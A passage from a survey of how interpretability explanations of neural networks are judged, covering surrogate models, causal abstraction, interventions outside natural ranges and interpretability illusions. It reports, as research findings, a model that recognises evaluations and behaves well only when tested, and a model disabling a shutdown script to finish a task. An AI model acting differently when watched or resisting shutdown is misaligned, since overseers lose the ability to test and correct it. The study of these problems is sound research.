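In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, Páez compares rule lists and small decision trees to toy models such as the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. A toy model in science usually targets the same part of the world as a more detailed model, whereas a surrogate targets another model, which may itself track only useful correlations. Páez concludes that the usual accounts of how a model represents its target, such as structural match or similarity, do not work for surrogates, and that an account must include the people who use them. Users understand the system to the degree that they can use it, manipulate it and draw correct inferences about it. On this view, only studies of users can establish when a decision tree has grown too large to help.

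Páez restricts the claim to understanding what a system computes, not the algorithm it uses. His argument therefore supports giving doctors a readable summary of a diabetes predictor, but not a false account of the predictor's internal steps.

Idealisation could also become an excuse for any error. In *Do DNNs explain the visual system?*, Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues suggest limiting it by requiring a model to be accurate about the features that the modeller attributes to the system. Neuroscientists who compare a deep network with the brain's visual pathway don't claim that each layer has as many units as the matching brain area has neurons, so a difference in number is no objection. Some do claim that successive layers correspond to successive areas, and that claim could be false. Colaço and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Sexton and Love, in which activity from even the earlier areas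 reproduced the network's performance only when the experimenters mapped it to a late layer.

Surrogate A is acceptable by this standard if its author attributes only the relation between x and z to the system, but wrong if the author also attributes m to it. Rudin's complaint about ProPublica fits this standard, because ProPublica attributed its own model's dependence on race to COMPAS.

### Judging explanations by practical tasks

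Some researchers go further and judge explanations by what people can do with them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for a larger goal. The team thinks researchers should judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by how much it helps with such tasks, not by how closely it approximates the network.

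The argument draws on the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activations as combinations of a few features that are easier to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 working on them and measured how accurately the features reconstructed the activations. Some designs reduced the error, but the team could not say what a smaller error made possible. It learned more from practical tests. The researchers had expected classifiers built on these features to cope better with unfamiliar kinds of input, but they mostly did not. The features did help people discover things they had not thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model.

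Their main example comes from Anthropic, whose Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0 per cent rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaving well on them. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to derive a direction associated with being tested. When they subtracted this direction from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour reappeared in about 8 per cent of cases. Nanda (2025) stresses in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

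The example shows that a partial account can be useful, but it is weaker evidence that the account is correct. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether such a change in behaviour comes from suppressing the recognition of tests or from a side effect of the intervention, and the 8 per cent figure is consistent with both.

One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that important discoveries tend to come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team concedes that this might be true and wants part of the field to work that way, but expects too many researchers to choose such work anyway because they find it appealing.

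*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later reply, separates learning how a model works from improving a chosen metric. It predicts that researchers will pursue the metric at the expense of the learning, because improvement in a number is easier to recognise. Its example is a method that uses one language model to describe another's activations in words. The method's developers admit that the descriptions could include structure that the activations do not contain, so a description might be useful without being true of the model.

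The DeepMind team's partial answer is that a proxy task can itself test understanding. The team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. After reading the model's written reasoning, the researchers suspected that it was failing to reconcile instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied. This result supports their explanation because the model could have kept disabling the script, although a firmer instruction might also have overridden a real tendency to resist shutdown.

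A measure of usefulness needs the same controls as any other score. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the team's pragmatism but points out that a benchmark can give an artefact a high score if nobody compares the result with a suitable baseline, as the probe on the randomised BERT illustrates.

### Explanations waiting to be discovered

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend a realist alternative, on which trained networks already contain explanations that researchers have to find. A long record of a pendulum's positions can be compressed into an equation and a starting state because the pendulum follows a law. Training data inherit similar regularities from the world. They argue that a network that performs well on new inputs must have learned some of these regularities, so it too has compressible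 internal structure. They use the term "ur-explanation" for the idealised account of a network's behaviour in terms of that structure.

They distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness requires a surrogate to give the same outputs as the network. Explanatory faithfulness requires its intermediate state at each layer to match the network's activations there, over some distribution of inputs. By this stricter standard, surrogate A is unfaithful to its system whatever its purpose. The pragmatist counts the error in m only if the purpose includes questions about m, whereas the realist always counts it.

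*Evaluating Explanations* describes a dispute that supports the realist's view. Two groups of researchers studied networks that had learned the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that cannot both be right. Both groups wanted to know how the network computes its answer, so we can't resolve the conflict by saying that their explanations served different purposes.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out some of the gaps in the argument from generalisation. A network may have memorised its answers or rely on a collection of faulty rules of thumb, in which case its ur-explanation would be accurate but uninteresting. The network's structure may also involve concepts that people cannot grasp. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that humans can understand most of what matters in a network's behaviour, a principle they call explanatory optimism, but leave the arguments for it to future work.

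Realists also accept that the best explanation depends on who wants it. Someone who needs a safety guarantee requires more precision than someone who wants to steer a model roughly. A method such as the sparse autoencoder already assumes that features are sparse and linear, and the realists' definition of faithfulness requires a distribution of inputs and a measure of how closely two states match. Realists therefore have to make much the same choices as pragmatists, but they deny that questions about the internal steps are optional.

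### Explanatory virtues

If there is a true explanation to find, researchers need a way to recognise it. *Evaluating Explanations*, by the same authors, collects properties that philosophers of science regard as signs of truth and defines them mathematically. Accuracy is the probability that an explanation gives to the observations used to develop it. Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to later observations, like performance on a held-out test set.

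Co-explanation measures whether E connects observations that would otherwise look separate:

co-explanation = log₂ [ P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E) ].

Suppose two neurons are always on together or off together, and each is on for half the inputs. An explanation that traces both to one feature assigns probability 1/2 to their joint state on each input. Multiplying the neurons' separate probabilities gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The ratio is 2, or 1 bit per input, so the explanation scores 10 bits over ten inputs. An explanation that treats the neurons as independent predicts each neuron equally well but scores 0.

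Another virtue, which comes from the physicist David Deutsch, is that a good explanation is hard to vary. In the paper's version, every small edit to the explanation should fail to raise the score

log₂ P(observations | E) − k(E),

where k(E) is the explanation's complexity. Suppose an explanation takes 20 bits and gives the observations a probability of 2⁻³⁰, for a score of −50. Adding an exception for one awkward case costs 8 bits and raises the probability to 2⁻²⁷. The score falls to −55, so the exception is not worth having. The test only compares an explanation with its close neighbours, however, and a poor explanation can pass it if the better ones are far away.

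Simplicity is harder to assess because its measures can disagree. Suppose one explanation is a lookup table with 1,000 entries and another is a rule with five parts. Counting entities may favour the table, since it is a single entity, while counting bits will probably favour the rule. A third measure, the length of the shortest program that generates the explanation, can give another ranking. Without an independent reason to prefer one measure, an appeal to simplicity doesn't settle which explanation to choose.

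The framework also counts practical success as a kind of fruitfulness. Google DeepMind treats practical success as the aim, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat it as evidence that an explanation is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adopts part of their approach, using virtues to narrow the class of admissible explanations or to weight them, but notes that several incompatible explanations can remain.

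### Preferring the most concise explanation

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, May 2026) uses simplicity to rank explanations. It builds on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account, and Ayonrinde is a co-author. Gauderis and colleagues doubt that a network's layers are always the right units, because the same computation can often run in one layer or several. They therefore allow other ways of dividing the network into parts, and require the explanation of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what that part does, within a chosen tolerance. Among the explanations that meet this requirement, they rank the most concise as best.

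They estimate conciseness with the sum

L = L_rep + L_int.

L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect. L_int is the number needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader already has. Suppose a network has one component that takes 100 bits to describe and 30 to interpret. An investigator splits it into two parts of 25 bits each, with 10 bits for the wiring, so L_rep falls from 100 to 60. If the new parts take 50 bits to interpret, the total falls from 130 to 110 and the split improves the explanation. If they take 80 bits, the total rises to 140, and the split makes the network harder to understand even though it shortens the description.

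The rule forbids the common shortcut of treating any compression of a network as progress. It is hard to apply because L_int varies from reader to reader and there is no agreed way to measure it. Gauderis and colleagues show that compression is sure to help if the code used to measure L_rep gives shorter descriptions to parts that people find easier to interpret, but choosing such a code requires already having a good idea of which parts those are.

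Under the proposal, faithfulness too depends on the interpreter, who chooses how much error to tolerate, how to measure it, and whether to check the parts on ordinary data or under interventions. "The most concise faithful explanation" therefore refers to a specific explanation only after someone has made those choices.

### Choosing a favourable task

If validity depends on the task, an author can pick the task on which a favoured explanation does best. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework does not prevent this. Surrogates A and B show that a small change to the task can be enough. Suppose 30 per cent of the queries are interventions that set m to 3, 6 or 9, and the rest are ordinary predictions. The table gives the expected errors under three reasonable discrepancies.

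| Discrepancy in z | Surrogate A | Surrogate B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | 0.6 | 1 | A |
| Squared difference | 1.4 | 1 | B |
| 1 for any mismatch, 0 otherwise | 0.3 | 1 | A |

An author who prefers B can report only the squared difference. They can get a favourable result even more easily by restricting the admissible class, since an explanation with no alternatives always ranks first.

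Declaring the task before running the experiment prevents the author from switching measures after seeing the results. It also lets readers treat a short list of candidates as an assumption rather than a finding, and lets other researchers repeat the comparison with a different discrepancy or a wider class. Reporting the residual error also helps. With only A and B in the class, the residual error under the absolute difference is 0.6, and adding the system's own equations can reduce it to 0.

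Declaring a task in advance offers less protection if the author has already tried several tasks in private. It also doesn't ensure that the task matters. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a benchmark of such cases, even one declared in advance, but would miss strategic deception.

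The DeepMind team lets researchers choose a proxy task after an exploratory project has produced its insights. This is reasonable for deciding which ideas to pursue, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also exempts exploratory work from its requirements. But success on a task chosen to fit an insight is weak evidence for that insight, so the explanation still needs to be tested on new cases. The hidden-goal exercise provides stronger evidence because the researchers looking for the goal did not know what it was and had no part in choosing it.

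A declaration must also be more specific than a statement of purpose. For "controlling z through m", B is the better surrogate when the interventions set m to 3, 6 or 9. When they set m to 0, 1 or 2, A's average error is 1/3 and B's is still 1, so A is the better surrogate for control as well.

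## Which inputs and interventions must be covered

The choice between surrogates A and B can depend on which values of m the investigator tests. Researchers disagree about how wide a range of conditions the tests should cover for any surrogate. On a narrow view, a surrogate explains the behaviour defined by P_U, so errors on inputs or internal states that never occur under P_U don't count. On a broad view, an explanation should describe how the system works, including what it would do in circumstances that have not yet arisen.

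### States the system never reaches

Méloux and colleagues built a small example where the two views disagree. An input X, which is 0 or 1, determines M, which determines the output Y. M has four possible values, but X only sets it to 0 or 2. The system outputs 1 when M is above 1.5. One surrogate outputs 1 when M is at least 2, and the other when M is at least 1.

| M | Occurs naturally | Y in the system | Y with threshold 2 | Y with threshold 1 |
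|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | No | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | No | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both surrogates give the correct output for every input, and also when an experimenter copies M from one ordinary run into another, because the copied value is always 0 or 2. They differ only at M = 1, a value that an experimenter has to set directly. Méloux and colleagues count the surrogate with threshold 1 as invalid, and their Causal Abstraction Error detects the error because top-down sampling draws M from all four values. They report that interchange-intervention accuracy detected it too, which is possible only if some of the runs reached M = 1.

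The error doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict Y from X, but it does to an engineer who plans to change how X determines M, because the new version might produce M = 1.

Wider testing can also make surrogates harder to tell apart. The unmapped-variable test did this to the two surrogates here by raising the correct one's error, as random perturbations can.

### Inputs that always agree

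Restricting the inputs can hide which of them matters. Suppose a system has two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal, so the only cases are (0, 0) and (1, 1). The system copies x1 to an internal variable h and copies h to the output, while x2 has no effect on the output. The surrogate has three variables, with the first copied to the second and the second to the third. The abstraction map matches the second and third to h and the output, but matches the first to x2 instead of x1.

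The surrogate matches the system in every test that changes only h. With inputs (0, 0) and h set to 1, both output 1, and with inputs (1, 1) and h set to 0, both output 0. But the surrogate implies that x2 determines the output, so it predicts 0 for the input (1, 0), where the system outputs 1.

One response is to state that the explanation holds only when x1 = x2. Stating such conditions is good practice, because networks sometimes learn rules that work on nearly all their inputs but have exceptions that are easy to construct, and an explanation of typical behaviour shouldn't have to cover those exceptions. Under this condition the surrogate's predictions are correct, but it still identifies the wrong input as the cause.

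Changing one input while holding the other fixed would expose the surrogate's mistake about the mechanism. But the two inputs always move together under P_U, so this test requires an input that never occurs there, such as (0, 1). Anyone who thinks the surrogate is wrong about the mechanism has therefore already accepted that evidence from outside P_U can count.

The broad view also has a limit, because for any surrogate and any finite set of tested inputs, there could be a system that matches the surrogate on all of those inputs but differs on another. Extending a surrogate beyond the tested inputs therefore always requires an assumption about the system, such as that it responds similarly to similar inputs.

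### Simplified models on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in trained networks in an early study, *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They tested the common practice of simplifying a network's activations before interpreting them. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types nested up to 10 deep. The task was to predict the correct closing bracket when its opening partner was at least 10 positions earlier.

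The researchers then simplified the second attention layer, which finds the most recent unmatched bracket by comparing vectors called keys and queries. In one version, they kept only the few directions along which these vectors varied most. In another, they replaced each vector with the nearest of a fixed set of typical ones. They fitted both simplifications to 1,000 training sequences. A third version made the layer attend only to the position with the highest score, which required no data.

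With only four directions left, the simplified model matched the original's predictions almost 100 per cent of the time on bracket patterns from the training set. It often disagreed with the original on new patterns, which the original still handled almost perfectly. On nesting deeper than any in training, the original was right about 75 per cent of the time. A simplified version with eight directions did worse than the original there, partly because it failed on some brackets at depths 11 and 12 that the original got right.

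The third version erred in the opposite direction. It closely matched the original network except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Anyone relying on it would have expected the network to generalise better than it does.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no discernible difference. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. Simplifying one particular head reduced the match rate on those words to 75 per cent in Java and to as little as 61 per cent in the other languages.

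A likely reason is that the directions with the most variance are not always the ones a network needs for unusual cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this with a network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two principal components with the greatest variance preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the experimenters kept at least four.

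In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" for individual neurons in BERT. Researchers often infer a neuron's role from the inputs that activate it most strongly in a particular collection of text. If a neuron's strongest examples are all match results in a set of news articles but all recipes in a set of magazines, someone who read only one list would assign the neuron a simple meaning that it doesn't have. Friedman and colleagues point to a parallel in neuroscience. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, so early experiments with simple bars and grids could never have revealed what those cells do.

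These results come from small or early models, and Friedman and colleagues simplified only one component at a time. Later work suggests the problem is wider. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites studies from 2025 in which circuits and sparse autoencoders often failed to generalise. But the bracket circuit that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse transformer correctly predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it.

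### Interventions outside the natural range

Testing too widely can also give misleading results. An intervention can put a network into a state that no input produces, and the network's response may then depend on a mechanism it never otherwise uses.

Even copying natural values can create an unnatural state. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with two activations whose natural values fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They also tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search, which looks for a rotation that separates a network's variables. With each method, the altered states differed from natural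 states by more than natural states differ from one another.

Some divergence is harmless. If the next layer uses only the sum of two activations, raising one by 5 and lowering the other by 5 has no effect on anything later. Grant and colleagues contrast this with divergence that activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent on natural inputs. In their example, a network computes three units from four activations h1 to h4:

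- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network outputs "class A" if its unit values sum to more than zero, and "class B" otherwise. Each class has two natural states. To turn a class B state into class A, the experimenter adds the difference between the two class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Activations | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
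|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, shifted | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The intervention works both times, but in the first case the answer changes only because of unit 3, which is never active in a natural state. That success therefore doesn't confirm that the network normally uses the shift to identify class A. An intervention can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. When Grant and colleagues added a third class and a context variable to the network, the altered state changed the answer to the third class once the context variable passed 0.75. Without the intervention, this never happened when the variable was below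 1.

As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues change how distributed alignment search learns its rotation by adding a penalty for the distance between each altered state and the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering interchange-intervention accuracy. In small artificial tasks, a version of the penalty also produced alignments that transferred better to new classes. However, the penalty reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues say that it lowers the risk of hidden pathways but does not rule them out.

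Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether distance from the natural states reveals the harmful cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They set each pathway's threshold just above the highest level any test prompt reached, so the models behaved as before on those prompts. Switching the pathways off then showed exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

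Distance from the natural states was a poor indicator of false success. On a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she", two standard distance measures had an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance. False successes were often closer to the natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking intervention change the model's choice, whereas genuine successes often require larger changes.

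Searching for the best intervention made the problem worse. On the same task, Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. Between 81 and 100 per cent of the search's successes came mostly through these pathways, so high interchange-intervention accuracy would not have been evidence about the models' own mechanism.

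Liu and Chen propose checking the later layers instead. They hold each neuron there within the range it shows in ordinary runs with the same output, and measure how much of the decision disappears. The check had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it was between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models.

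Planted pathways show what can go wrong, but not how often it does. In the unmodified models, the check flagged at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions by standard methods. The exception was a search that Liu and Chen had barred from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. In one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the check flagged about 30 per cent of that search's successes on subject–verb agreement. The low figure for standard methods is reassuring only about pathways that involve individual neurons outside their range. In the models with planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94 per cent of the false successes of that kind, but at most 2.6 per cent of those that involved only unusual combinations.

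### Average and worst-case error

After choosing the inputs and interventions, the investigator must then combine the errors into an overall judgment. Fabio Zennaro and colleagues (2023) use the largest error over all interventions, while Méloux and colleagues use the average, partly because it is easier to estimate by sampling.

The error of the surrogate with threshold 1 depends on which inputs and interventions are covered. Its average error is 0 over natural inputs, but rises to 0.25 if the investigator sets M to each of its four values equally often. The worst-case error over those four values is 1, the maximum for an output of 0 or 1.

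Average error and worst-case error can also rank surrogates differently. Suppose one surrogate is wrong by 100 on one case in a thousand and exact on the rest, while another is wrong by 0.2 on every case. The first has the lower average error, 0.1 against 0.2, but its worst error is 500 times as large. An engineer estimating a factory's yearly energy use might prefer the first, while an engineer checking that a boiler never exceeds its pressure limit would want the second. An investigator can combine the two measures, for instance by averaging the error over inputs for each intervention and reporting the largest of these averages.

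A single bad case found by sampling proves that the worst-case error is large, but showing that it is small usually takes a proof like those of Hadad and colleagues.

### The cost of finding rare errors

If a surrogate is wrong on a share p of cases, the chance that n random cases reveal no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one error, an investigator therefore needs

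n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

cases, where the approximation holds for small p. An error on 1 per cent of cases takes 299 samples, and an error on 0.1 per cent takes 2,995. The same formula shows how much a clean record is worth. After 3,000 random cases without an error, the investigator can be 95 per cent confident that the surrogate is wrong on less than about 0.1 per cent of them.

Méloux and colleagues tested how the number of interventions needed to detect an error grows with the size of the surrogate. They used Tracr, the tool that turns written programs into transformers, to compile programs that rank the tokens in a sequence from smallest to largest. When the first token is the smallest, the wrong surrogate gives it the highest rank instead of the lowest. In a random sequence of ℓ different tokens, this happens with probability 1/ℓ. For lengths from 2 to 15, the number of interventions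 needed to detect the error with 95 per cent power was close to their calculated value of about 2.5ℓ.

The 3/p rule would give 3ℓ rather than 2.5ℓ, partly because it is an approximation that overstates the number of samples needed when errors are common. The exact formula gives about 2.2ℓ at length 2 and 2.9ℓ at length 15, so 2.5ℓ is a reasonable middle value. At length 15, 2.5ℓ is about 38 samples, which have a 93 per cent chance of including an error. The definition of detection may also matter. In their other power tests, Méloux and colleagues count a wrong surrogate as detected when a Mann–Whitney test, which compares two sets of scores by rank, separates its scores from those of a correct one. This may take a different number of samples than catching a single error.

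The result suggests that the number of tests needed to find an error depends on how rare the error is, not on the transformer's depth or width. How rare it is depends on how the investigator samples. In the case with M = 1, the error has probability zero under natural inputs, so testing on them will never reveal it. If the investigator sets M to each of its four values equally often, 11 tests have a 95 per cent chance of revealing it.

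### Which evidence suits which use

New samples from P_U are the right evidence for a surrogate used to predict outputs on familiar inputs, as long as someone also checks that the inputs in use still resemble those samples. A surrogate meant for unfamiliar inputs needs a harder test. Friedman and colleagues found the gap because they held out whole bracket patterns and programming languages. Testing on a random sample of held-out sequences with familiar patterns would not have revealed it.

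To test a claim about the mechanism a network normally uses, researchers need interventions that stay close to natural states. They can check a result by moving the altered state back among the natural states of the intended class and repeating the intervention. When Grant and colleagues do this in their example, unit 3 becomes inactive and the answer no longer changes to class A, so the original success was poor evidence about how the network recognises that class. If an effect survives this check and also holds under wider interventions, the narrow and broad views lead to the same conclusion about it.

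If someone plans to edit a network's activations, the surrogate must cover the states those edits will create, whether or not they are natural, including any normally silent pathways the edits activate. Liu and Chen accept that unnatural activity may not undermine a claim that a set of directions is enough to control behaviour. If an adversary can choose the inputs, average error under P_U is the wrong measure, because the adversary will look for inputs where the surrogate fails. A proof over all permitted inputs would settle whether such inputs exist, and a determined search for failures is the next best evidence.

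The surrogate with threshold 1 therefore predicts Y from X well enough for the system as it stands, but not for someone who may set M to 1. If an engineer has modified the system and doesn't know which situation applies, a record of the values M takes in use will help them decide.

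## Whether the evidence singles out one surrogate

Even when the inputs and interventions to test are fixed, several surrogates may pass every test. If they describe different mechanisms, the results do not show which one is right. The problem starts with the choice of abstraction map, because a surrogate that fails under one map can pass under another.

### Rescaling the chain

In the opening section, the system computes m = 2x and z = m + 3, and the rejected surrogate computes m = 3x and z = (2/3)m + 3. It was rejected on the assumption that m stands for the same quantity in both.

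Suppose instead that the surrogate's m stands for 1.5 times the system's m. Setting the system's m to 6 now corresponds to setting the surrogate's m to 9, and both give z = 9. In general, setting the system's m to a corresponds to setting the surrogate's m to 1.5a, and both give z = a + 3, since (2/3)(1.5a) + 3 = a + 3. The rejected surrogate therefore matches the system under every intervention, as does any surrogate with m = kx and z = (2/k)m + 3, where k is not zero, if its m stands for k/2 times the system's m.

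Few people would call these rival explanations, just as few would call forecasts in Celsius and Fahrenheit rivals. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) gives the general rule that if a surrogate is an exact abstraction of a system, it is also an exact abstraction of any one-to-one re-description of that system. It also points out that exactness does not establish where in the system each of the surrogate's variables is located.

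The units still matter to anyone who uses the surrogate to choose a value for the system's m. The investigator therefore has to state the map along with the surrogate, preferably before the tests, so that they can't pick whichever map makes the surrogate pass.

### Trivial implementation

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a more extreme version of this problem in 1988. He argued that, if any mapping between states is allowed, every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that steps through a limited set of states. John Searle similarly argued that so many molecules move in the wall behind him that some pattern of their movement would match the steps of WordStar, a word processor of the time.

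Suppose a rock warms in the sun and passes through the states r1, r2, r3 and r4 in four successive minutes, while a traffic light goes red, green, amber, red. If we map r1 and r4 to red, r2 to green and r3 to amber, every step of the rock matches a step of the light. We can build such a mapping for any sequence, as long as the rock never returns to exactly the same state.

David Chalmers replied in the 1990s that to implement a computation, a system must also make the right transitions from states it did not happen to occupy, and we have no assurance that the rock would. He also divided the computation's state into several components and required each to correspond to a distinct part of the system, with matching causal relations between the parts. Geiger and colleagues find this reply compelling, and constructive abstraction meets both requirements.

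In trained networks, the distinct parts often appear only after researchers recode the activations with a one-to-one function, such as the rotation in distributed alignment search. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't limit the recoding to rotations, and Geiger and colleagues warn that looser limits on it may allow too many claims about what a system represents.

### Aligning any algorithm with any network

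Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens without such a limit. For any network and any algorithm that meet five conditions, some recoding makes the algorithm a perfect abstraction of the network under interchange interventions. The conditions are:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as text and digital images can.
2. Different inputs give different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
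3. In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that the second almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem to satisfy it in practice.

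A toy system shows how much freedom an unrestricted map has. The system takes two bits, a and b, computes h = 2a + b, and looks up the output, which is 1 if h is 1 or 2 and 0 otherwise. The output is therefore a XOR b. According to the surrogate, the system first computes v = a AND b and w = a OR b, then outputs 1 if w is 1 and v is 0. The map reads v and w from h as follows.

| h | Inputs that produce it | v | w | Output in both models |
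|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 0, 1 and 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | None | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A third label distinguishes 1 from 2 and uses the spare values 5, 6 and 7, which keeps the map one-to-one. Copying v from a run on inputs 1, 1 into a run on inputs 0, 0 gives v = 1 and w = 0, a combination that no input produces. The map sends this combination to h = 4, where the system outputs 0, as the surrogate predicts. The system's output also matches the surrogate's prediction for every other swap. But under a different map, the system matches a rival surrogate equally well, one that stores a and then computes a XOR b. The system itself only looks up an answer in a table.

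Such a map might exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. In one task, a small network decides whether two pairs of vectors show the same relation (both equal or both unequal), which the logic circuit in the opening section does for bits. They tested the network with no map, which required each variable to occupy its own neurons, with linear maps like those used in distributed alignment search, and with maps computed by a reversible neural network.

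For two of the three algorithms tested, interchange-intervention accuracy fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps but was close to perfect in every layer with the reversible network as the map. An investigator who used only linear maps might have concluded that the network keeps the equality variables in its earlier layers. The most complex maps also reached more than 80 per cent accuracy on networks with random weights. The third algorithm stayed near 50 per cent with every map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of the maps they used.

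The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia language models of 31 million to 410 million parameters. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records the order in which the two names appear. Only the two larger models learn the task, yet the researchers could align the algorithm with every model, and the alignment was perfect for models with random weights. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave near-perfect accuracy at every step tested, including before training began.

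The theorem does not cover the random networks, because they don't solve the task. The experiments therefore show a wider problem than the proof does. The problem probably arises because a powerful map, like a powerful probe, can do the computation itself.

### Directions that only seem to carry a variable

This is less of a risk with linear maps, but they can also give misleading results. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that arises when an experimenter copies a network's position along a single direction in activation space.

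A state with three numbers, s, p and q, is enough to produce it. Both s and p are 1 for inputs whose answer is yes and −1 for inputs whose answer is no, while q is always 0. The system answers yes if s + 3q is positive, so p has no effect. Copying the position along the direction halfway between p and q from a "yes" run into a "no" run moves p from −1 to 0 and q from 0 to 1. Then s + 3q becomes −1 + 3 = 2, and the answer changes to yes.

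Swaps the other way also succeed, so the test suggests that this direction carries the answer. In ordinary runs, though, p never affects the output and q never varies. The swaps succeed because they use p to change q, which can affect the output when it varies. They leave s, the variable that determines the output in ordinary runs, unchanged.

In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that it is not inherently wrong for an intervention to involve directions that later layers ignore. Suppose a network stores a variable equally in two neurons and the next layer reads only the first. The direction that represents the variable then lies partly along a neuron with no effect, but the network still uses the variable. An ignored component is therefore not enough to prove an illusion. Wu and Geiger's group also pointed out that their method still lets people predict and manipulate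 the network. That will satisfy someone who only wants control, but Makelov's group was asking which mechanism the network normally uses.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, start with a language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. They imagine adding a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect the model's behaviour. A map can still combine this neuron with the direction that controls verb number. Swaps along that combination then make it look as if the model uses "is" after "the man" and "are" after "the woman". The paper calls such a combination a parasite feature. In a real model, both directions may be active and useful for other purposes, so the problem need not involve a direction the model ignores.

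They prove that a linear map can always build a parasite if one direction separates the inputs into two classes, another steers the output, and the classes are compact enough. The proof doesn't require the two directions to be related. For example, suppose the classes lie at least 4 units apart along the first direction, and changing the answer may require a move of up to 6 units along the second. The map then has to multiply differences by slightly more than 6/4 = 1.5. If members of the same class differ by at most 0.5, swaps within a class will move the state by at most about 0.75. These swaps don't change the answer as long as every natural state is farther than that from the edge of its output region, say 1 unit away.

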